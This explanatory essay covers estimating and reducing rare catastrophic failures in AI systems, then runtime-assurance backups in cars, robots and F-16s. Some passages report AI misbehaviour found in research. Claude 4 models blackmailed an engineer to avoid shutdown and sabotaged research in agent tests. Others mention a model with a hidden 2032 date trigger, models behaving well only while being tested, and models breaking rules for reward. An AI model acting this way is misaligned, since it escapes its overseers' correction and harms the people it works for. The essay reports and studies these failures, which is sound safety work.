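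Forecasters would have had two ways to notice an error like the one in the Lee forecast. A physics-based model might have shown a much stronger storm, but such models also raise false alarms, so a forecaster who always believed the more alarming forecast would often warn people needlessly. Satellites and aircraft would also have shown the storm strengthening while the AI model showed it weakening. By then, though, people on the coast would have lost some of the several days they need to evacuate.

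## Language models trained on rare catastrophic prompts

Sun and colleagues knew exactly which storms were missing from their weather models' training data, but developers of language models usually can't list the prompts on which a model would fail dangerously, because users can type anything. They can still use adversarial training, with paid testers searching for such prompts.

### A filter for injuries in stories

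Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model trained on fan fiction received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. It failed if the new sentence introduced a physical injury to any character. A smaller classifier model scored each continuation for injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold and generated another. The team applied exception training to this classifier, which was the outer layer, and not to the story generator.

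The researchers trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets, then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets in which someone was injured but which the classifier passed as safe. In the second, another language model paraphrased these snippets. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with an editing tool that helped them find ones that fooled the classifier faster. About 19,000 snippets from the three rounds replaced ordinary ones in the training data.

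Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary snippets. Of 100,033 new snippets in the test set, 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier missed two of these and the retrained versions missed two or three, which is too few to compare the classifiers. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, two misses in 2,447 give a 95% upper bound of about 0.26% on the miss rate, three times the observed 0.08%. Retraining could have halved the true rate without the test detecting it.

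Much of the reliability came from a very strict threshold, at which the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. A story can continue in many harmless ways, so a false alarm only means another attempt, whereas in the Thai clinics it could mean a day's travel for a patient. Even at this threshold, about one in 36,000 of the test snippets that the original classifier let through contained an injury. At that rate, a service publishing a million sentences would publish about 27 that contain injuries.

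Retraining made failures take longer to find. With the editing tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The earlier classifiers also misclassified most of the snippets that the final one got wrong, so retraining had apparently removed old failures without creating many new ones.

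The remaining failures also seemed milder, often implying an injury without describing it, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. But team members who searched using different strategies from the contractors' still found failures with direct injuries. The training had therefore covered the problem less thoroughly than the contractors' longer search times suggested.

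### Failures nobody searched for

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a model trained on rare catastrophic prompts can still fail in several ways. Ordinary users may type something no tester tried, and attackers may search harder than the testers did. A capable model with harmful aims might also recognise tests and behave well until they are over. Because some failures are too rare to find, the Center wants to estimate a model's failure rate without first finding a failure.

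Let D be a distribution of inputs x, M(x) the model's output, and C a detector that gives 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

P = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

Low-probability estimation means estimating a probability that is too small to measure by random sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the longer-term plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

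If a model fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries 100,000 random inputs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a failure. If the tester sees none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 100,000, which is 30,000 times the true rate. A service that used this model to answer a billion queries a day would fail about once a day.

A change in the inputs can also make a rare failure common. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that behaves normally unless its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some news articles, but the model might detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. With a good estimator, they could randomise the names and other details so that a tiny share of the articles looked right, then estimate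 the failure rate over all of them. They would not need to write a convincing article themselves, but they would still have to think of varying the date.

### Two ways to estimate a tiny probability

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change:

P = E[C(M(x)) × D(x)/Q(x)], with x drawn from Q

Suppose a model fails only when three particular words appear in three particular places, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing there. The failure probability is then one in a billion. If Q raises each word's chance to one half, one sample in eight fails. Each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹, and an eighth of that is the original one in a billion. A few hundred samples are enough for a good estimate, but only if the search for Q has found the right words. If it has missed them, the estimate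 will probably be zero.

Activation-based methods use a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced one such method, called quadratic logit decomposition. It runs the model on random inputs and splits each set of final-layer activations into two parts, one chosen for its relevance to the rare output being studied and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part. With 100,000 inputs, this gives 10 billion combinations, some of which may produce that output even if none of the original inputs did.

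The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. The Alignment Research Center gives a more extreme example of the same reasoning, in which an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if one underlying condition activates all 20, the probability is 1%.

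Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two or four layers. They counted a "catastrophe" whenever the model ranked a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities of these catastrophes were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. According to Hilton, each method had enough computing power to run the model about 100,000 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate, the activation method came second, and both beat random sampling.

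That ranking relied on adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not know in practice. Wu and Hilton made the adjustment because their score was infinite for any estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced the score with one that can handle zeros. They found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events, while the activation method tended to overestimate their probabilities.

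They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the failure, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If one in ten is kept at each of nine stages, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could score better because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates the risk.

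These transformers had only about a million parameters, far fewer than current models. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes newer algorithms that sometimes match the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation, and have an even larger advantage for rare events. So far the result covers only networks with random weights, which haven't been trained and so can't contain a learned rule like the one about 2032.

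*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) already applies a narrower form of importance sampling to full language models, to estimate how often a given query leads to a harmful answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer many times and a harmful one once. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrects for the difference between the two versions. It works for any query a tester supplies, but the tester still has to find the dangerous ones.

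### From a test set to a deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test even though p is 1 in 10,000 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. Measuring p lets developers tell such queries apart even when nothing goes wrong in the test. Jones and colleagues then use extreme-value statistics to extrapolate from these measurements, much as engineers estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

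They first convert each probability into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a higher score. For many distributions, its logarithm is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n and solve for ψ:

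Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The formula p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) turns the score ψ back into a probability. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose a test with 1,000 queries gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. The first two rows of the table describe the range of the test, and the others are forecasts.

| Number of queries, n | Score exceeded by one query in n | Elicitation probability |
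|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who collected one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But among 100,000 queries, the worst would probably produce a harmful answer about once in every 60 tries. Anyone who repeated that query 60 times would have a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer at least once.

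Jones and colleagues tested their method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

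The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown under different instructions from its operator. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In all these experiments, the test queries came from the same distribution as the later queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

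### A kind of failure missing from the test

Even with no change in the distribution, a small test can miss an entire kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analysed how this affects the forecast. They split its error into parts:

forecast − actual worst score = T + C − G + a remainder

T comes from using a few top scores to predict a much larger sample. It is positive on average for almost any practical choice of sample sizes, so the forecast usually overestimates risk. C depends on how the tail of the distribution curves away from a straight line, and it can be positive or negative. G appears when the deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of query that the test set happened to miss, and it makes the forecast too low.

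In the example above, suppose that one query in 50,000 is of a separate kind that produces a harmful answer half the time. A test with 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment with 100,000 would contain about two. The forecast for the worst query would still be about 1 in 60, but the true figure would probably be 1 in 2. The ten highest test scores would lie on the same line as before, so they would not reveal the problem.

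Schwarzer and Niekum tried to correct this by training the model so that its failures became easier to forecast. They repeatedly divided a pool of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and minimised

L = Σⱼ wⱼ × (Q̂ⱼ − Yⱼ)²

Here Yⱼ is the j-th highest risk score in the simulated deployment, Q̂ⱼ is the forecast of that score from the small set, and wⱼ is a weight. At first, this often made the models more predictable by making them worse, so the researchers blocked any part of the update that would raise a task's risk.

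In one experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, and a few were much more effective. The small test set usually contained none of these few. The new method reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on, so the typical error fell by a factor of about eight. Training directly against leaks reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 20. The two methods made leaks about equally unlikely, but the new one changed the model's ordinary behaviour far less.

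In the other experiment, a simulated agent had to avoid traps on a grid. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training on the same tasks (15). After a simple statistical correction to the forecasts, the reduction was 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

In both experiments, the training pool included the rare kind of failure. The final tests used new passwords and grid layouts, but the same kinds of dangerous prompts and traps. The method can therefore help when developers know about a type of failure that a small test is likely to miss. It hasn't been shown to help with novel outliers, since developers would have no examples of them to put in the pool.

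### Hard situations of another kind

Developers of general-purpose models need a model's training on some hard situations to improve its behaviour in others. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this an assumption and cites a case where it failed. Standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat, but not when it used software tools to carry out tasks as an agent.

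Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models. When tested as agents in fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misconduct in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

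| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much text resembling the tests, and the resulting model did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

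Good behaviour therefore carried over from chat to agents, a substantial change of setting. The subject changed less, since both the advice and the tests involved people or models who could reach a goal by breaking rules. Similarly, in the hurricane experiments, storms from another ocean helped because they worked the same way.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence that the training carries over, because those models had not trained on dilemmas like the test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful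 behaviour in untested scenarios.

Explanations may help because the same good behaviour can follow from many different rules. In a toy experiment, Anthropic researchers taught models different values and then trained them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model generalised from the examples in line with the values it had been taught, so the models expressed different preferences about art, transport and other subjects.

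Other 2026 studies found that some safety training carries over, but not reliably. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), training on a narrow set of safety examples reduced harmful answers even in categories excluded from the training data. However, the ranking of training approaches could change as the test questions became less like the training examples, so the best approach on familiar questions may not be the best on unfamiliar ones.

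*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) examines training on trick questions, which are meant to teach a model to look past the wording of a request. Its mathematical analysis suggests that this training also helps with new ways of disguising a harmful request if they overlap enough with the variations in the training questions. If there is little overlap, the training data do not guarantee any benefit.

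Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do a task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes models trained to imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks, both in flying a simulated quadcopter and in using customer-management software.

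Shen (2026) tested a larger change of task in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. Shen trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks in which it could earn more reward by breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on using an outside service. One version received reward only for the work, while another also lost reward for any violation. Shen tested both versions on unfamiliar tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. The version trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the other.

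The advantage was only 10.9 percentage points when the new tasks combined changing evidence rules with resource limits. In a third set, where an approval created new obligations, safe completion rose from 27.1% to 62.5%, but more than a third of attempts were still unsafe or incomplete.

These comparisons may overstate how much good behaviour carried over, because the version rewarded only for work had become worse than the original model. On one of the practice tasks, the original model broke a rule in 27.1% of attempts, the version rewarded only for work in 75.0%, and the version with the penalty in 8.3%. Shen found that the habit of breaking rules also carried over to new tasks. In another run without the penalty, the model eventually broke the rules for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts on one kind of task, even though only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations.

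## Aircraft and vehicles with a simple backup controller

Engineers who build cars, robots and aircraft have an advantage over developers of language models because known physical laws govern how these machines move. They can calculate how close a car can get to an obstacle and still stop, then add an outer layer that takes over at that distance, whatever the learned controller commands.

### The Simplex architecture

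The usual design for such a layer is the Simplex architecture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace it to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who is also one of their co-authors. Engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for this and related ways of checking an unproven controller while it operates. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe three components:

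- The high-performance controller does the job well but has no guarantee of safety. It is often a neural network.
- The safe controller is less capable but simple enough for engineers to analyse. It may only be able to stop the machine or hold it steady.
- The monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor relies on a recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can bring the machine back to safety. A state is whatever determines the machine's motion, such as its position and speed. Under the switching rule, the high-performance controller stays in charge only while its next action will keep the machine inside this region. If the monitor switched controllers only after the machine had left the region, the safe controller could no longer bring it back to safety.

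Like Koopman's checker, the monitor does not have to identify what went wrong. If a network steers towards a wall, the monitor reacts to the shrinking distance, whether the cause is fog, a software bug or a hacker. But the designers have to specify the region correctly, and the monitor needs accurate data on where the machine is within it.

### A stopping rule for a car

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), its backup takes 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes, and the brakes then slow it by 6 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

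d = v × t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

The recoverable region at this speed is every position more than 26.25 m from the nearest obstacle ahead, so the backup must act before the car gets closer than that. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels 1.5 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the backup whenever it measures less than 27.75 m.

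Suppose a stalled truck is 20 m ahead, but the sensor misses it and reports a building 80 m away. Because 80 m is more than 26.25 m, the monitor leaves the network in control. The assumption that the measured distance never exceeds the true one has failed, although the formula is still right and the brakes still work.

The table compares this failure with two others, ignoring the interval between checks.

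| Situation | Distance needed to stop | Distance at which the backup acts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 26.25 m | 26.25 m | None |
| Wet road, with braking of only 3 m/s² | 45 m | 26.25 m | 10.6 m/s |
| Oncoming car that keeps driving at 15 m/s | 71.25 m | 26.25 m | 27.7 m/s (both cars combined) |
| Sensor misses the obstacle until it is 15 m away | 26.25 m | 15 m | 11.6 m/s |

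In the second and third rows, the monitor measures the distance correctly but uses the wrong physical model. Engineers could avoid the wet-road crash by always assuming weak brakes, but the backup would then intervene at 45 m on dry roads too, where 26.25 m is enough. In city traffic, the backup would rarely let the network drive.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this drawback by calculating recoverable regions for many conditions in advance. The monitor then assembles the region that fits the current conditions, and it can also choose among several safe controllers. They tested the design on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned to follow paths by imitation. The monitor kept the robot safe when the team injected faults, and each decision took 0.028 milliseconds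 on average and 4.13 at worst. A car could similarly use one stopping distance for dry roads and another for wet ones, but mistaking a wet road for a dry one would then be a new way to fail.

The example also counts a stopped car as a safe one, which isn't always true in traffic.

### Two learned controllers with a backup

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems for two real machines. One was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a rod swinging freely from its end. The controller must keep the rod balanced upright. A pendulum has no equivalent of a car pulling over, so the safe controller must also keep the rod balanced, but with simpler mathematics.

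The high-performance controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters. The researchers trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly kept the better half of 50 candidate networks and produced new ones from them. They added random pushes during training, a mild form of exception training. The safe controller was a standard linear one that set the motor's voltage by multiplying the errors in the angles and speeds by fixed numbers.

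To describe the recoverable region, they used a single number that they call an instability index:

I = xᵀPx

Here x lists the two angles and their rates of change, and P is a matrix that determines how much each combination of them contributes to the index. The index is zero when the rod is balanced, and the states with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid that should lie inside the true recoverable region. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching between the controllers. For example, if the index were simply (rod angle/10°)², the monitor would switch to the safe controller at 10° and back to the network at about 3°.

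The monitor checked the current index but did not predict the next one, so a very bad command could have moved the pendulum out of the recoverable region between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction. They left it out to save computing time, since the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region and the problem never occurred in their tests. In simulations that started from points along the edge of the ellipsoid and varied the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, the safe controller recovered every time, but a damaged bearing could change those properties by more than 5%.

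In a test on the real pendulum, the team pushed it hard. The network's commands were making the rod unstable, so the monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the rod back near the balanced position and returned control to the network.

The monitor also switches when the network's answers arrive late. The deadline was 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds. By the rule of three, if the delays are independent, up to three answers in 10,000 could be late, or about one every 13 seconds at this control rate. That would be a concern if the network ran alone, but here a late answer only triggers the backup.

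The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre laboratory corridor with two turns. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, gave the rover's network the distances straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. The monitor used the same three distances to define three zones around the rover. The safe controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover, and a person had to give approval before the network could drive again.

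The researchers tested this in three ways:

- They drove the rover at a wall at about 3 m/s, its maximum speed, and the zones slowed it in time to prevent a collision.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the backup ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, which it had hardly done at lower speeds, but the zones limited its speed and it reached the end of the corridor.

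The network had been safe enough at its normal speed, and nobody had trained it or the monitor for the attack. This is the kind of protection Simplex is meant to provide for events outside the training data. Running the network and the monitor in separate parts of the computer also helped, because only the network's part had internet access.

These were individual runs, so they show that the switch can work but don't give a failure rate. As a compromise, Nesti and colleagues made the zones narrow at the sides, because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only two metres across. They set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so a slicker floor would require new ones. And since the network and the monitor shared one LiDAR, both could have missed a glass door that the laser passed through.

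### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

The US Air Force has operational experience with a similar arrangement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the capable but unproven controller is a human pilot. In hard turns, g-force can drain blood from a pilot's head and cause a blackout. Pilots also fly into the ground when they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying into terrain accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

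Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines the aircraft's position and motion with a model of its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, at the last moment when this will still work. The recoverable region is therefore every state from which this manoeuvre would clear the terrain. The system doesn't check whether the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious, and the pilot can override it.

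The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots in its first four months, the first by pulling an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Later, a foreign student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. Edwards AFB, where test pilots had proved the system, confirms that it activated as designed. According to Lockheed Martin, the pilot regained consciousness while the jet was rolling upright and then pulled up harder. The backup had to keep the aircraft safe for only a few seconds, until the pilot could fly again, but it can't land the plane if the pilot doesn't regain consciousness.

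Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, on a page from about 2019, when more than 600 F-16s had it. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. The saves alone can't establish that percentage. Even if the system had worked all 12 times a jet was about to crash, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 22%. A count of saves also omits any times the system should have acted but didn't, which are needed to calculate qₖ.

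Nuisance activations limit how cautious the system can be. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, so a system that pulled up too early would spoil attacks and give pilots a reason to switch it off. Air Combat Command's list of design requirements puts activating only when necessary ahead of preventing collisions. Waiting until the last moment helps avoid unnecessary activations, but it leaves little margin if the map or the performance model is wrong. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers. This suggests that pilots tolerate it, though a measured rate of unnecessary pull-ups would be stronger evidence.

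Crashes of F-16s without the system suggest what it might prevent, but they don't test it. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes three cases in Taiwan. Two pilots died after blackouts in 2020 and 2022, before the air force had the system. A third pilot blacked out in December 2025, and the jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated radio calls woke the pilot.

On January 6, 2026, Taiwan lost another F-16 without Auto GCAS during a night flight over the sea. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had radioed about a faulty mission computer, which left the pilot unable to see the jet's flight path or determine its altitude. The loss increased pressure to install Auto GCAS faster. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system would not have worked, because it gets its data from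 the same mission computer. If so, a single fault would have deprived both the pilot and the backup of the information they needed, which is known as a common-cause failure.

Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, crashed in Nevada in 2018 after blacking out during a manoeuvre that reached more than 8.5 g. He made no deliberate control input until about one second before impact. Engineers designed Auto GCAS for exactly this situation. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the official investigation doesn't mention whether the jet had the system or whether it was on, so the crash is not evidence that a working system failed.

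Auto GCAS also doesn't need a camera to recognise the ground, because the ground doesn't move and surveyors have already mapped it. A car's backup controller, however, has to detect other vehicles, pedestrians and fallen cargo itself.

### A backup for perception

In Perception Simplex, an earlier design by Bansal, Sha and others, a simple obstacle detector backs up the neural network that perceives the road. It groups LiDAR points by their geometry and detects that an object is present without classifying it. The detector applies the kind of abstract rule Marcus wanted, but doesn't learn it from examples.

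Because the method is simple, engineers can work out which obstacles it is guaranteed to detect. An obstacle at distance x must have a height y of at least

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 m. At 26.25 m, the distance that the car in the earlier example needed to stop, the guarantee covers obstacles at least 0.73 m tall. A fallen crate 0.5 m tall comes under the guarantee only within 15 m. To be sure of stopping for it, the car would have to drive no faster than about 10.7 m/s. The guarantee therefore depends on a speed limit, and lower obstacles require lower speeds.

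Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop whenever the network has missed an obstacle that might be a hazard. Because it has no lane information, it may stop for a car parked safely in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by giving the backup the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The backup then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

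Bansal and colleagues compared the designs in a driving simulator, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. They recorded the driving network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had failed to detect it. They ran each case ten times.

| | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in adjacent lane | Average time for completed routes |
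|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

None of the cars with a backup hit the obstacle in their own lane, but none finished the route either, because each run ended when the car stopped. In the adjacent-lane test, no car was in danger, but Perception Simplex prevented nine of ten from finishing. The improved version stopped three and made the others almost 50% slower. A taxi company might accept these stops and delays on a road full of hazards, but on an ordinary street it would probably lose passengers.

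The researchers replayed the wrong actions so that they tested the backup only when the network had failed, as an estimate of qₖ requires. With no collisions in ten runs, the 95% upper bound on the backup's failure rate is 26%. Ten similar runs in clear weather give no information about how the backup performs in fog.

In a separate test with another simulator, the backup sent the driving software the missed obstacle's location so the software could plan a new route around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. Rerouting worked when the software changed lanes before reaching the zone where the backup would brake. The driving network in the main experiment couldn't accept such input, so the team has not yet tested both improvements in one system.

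Letting a safety layer use a neural network's output is controversial, because the network may be wrong. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the function that supplies the output is independent of the one the safety layer protects, meaning that neither feeds information to the other. Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent in this sense. The guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection and assumes that lane detection is working. They argue that a car needs correct lane boundaries to drive safely in any case, much as it needs working brakes.

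That argument is weaker for rare events because the definition allows both functions to use the same camera and LiDAR. A snowstorm might hide a stalled car from the network and also shift its estimate of the lanes. The backup could then place the stalled car in the next lane and only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design is riskier than Perception Simplex when both functions fail, though under their model it is never riskier than the network alone.

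The guarantee also assumes that no sensor fails and that every obstacle stands still. It also holds for vehicles moving away from the car, so it is useful on a divided highway, but it doesn't cover a child running into the road.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want a similar layer around controllers that use foundation models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, they propose that a perception component should report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high or its operating assumptions no longer hold. A monitor could respond to "unknown" by slowing the vehicle, whereas a confident report of an empty road would not trigger it. However, the component must first detect that its input is unfamiliar, which image classifiers still do imperfectly.

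### Harm that the safe region leaves out

Even with perfect sensors and a perfect physics model, a monitor protects only against the kinds of harm its designers used to define the safe region. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a simulator by giving a car faulty high-level commands that sent it past a required checkpoint, into a restricted area, or on a route that would use up its fuel. All three can happen without the car crashing or leaving the road.

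In 108 runs, a Simplex monitor for collisions and road boundaries detected none of these faults. The car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no monitor. Tsai and Hariri then added the checkpoints, restricted areas and remaining fuel to the definition of the safe region, and had the monitor predict several steps ahead whether the car could still finish. The new monitor detected faults in 59% of runs and raised the success rate to 73%. The car still entered a restricted area in 15% of runs, compared with 31% without this monitor.

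The collision monitor had worked as its designers intended. It could respond to a collision risk even if nobody had listed the cause, but it could not respond to other kinds of harm. An unfamiliar event can involve a new cause or a new kind of harm. For example, if a bridge has collapsed, a sensor that detects only objects on the road may register nothing to avoid, although a fall would be worse than most collisions.

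Engineers can automate part of the design by having a computer calculate the safe region. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) reviews shields, which block or replace a learning system's unsafe actions. The computer uses a formal safety rule and a model of the environment to work out which actions can never lead to a violation. The shield permits all of these actions, so it is no more cautious than the rule requires. This works only if the model includes everything in the environment that affects safety, and the calculation can take too long for large environments.

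The survey also describes Fulton and Platzer's method for when the environment stops behaving as the model predicts. The learning system may then choose actions outside the proven strategy, but it learns to return to states that the model covers. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely, but the proof of safety does not apply again until the system returns to those states.

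## Robotaxis taught rare road scenes, and the recalls of 2025 and 2026

A backup controller that only measures distances doesn't respond to a school bus's flashing lights, lane-closure signs or a police officer's hand signals. Robotaxi companies therefore try to teach their driving software about such scenes. Recall documents from Waymo and its Amazon-owned competitor Zoox describe cases where the software still failed.

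### Where the rare scenes come from

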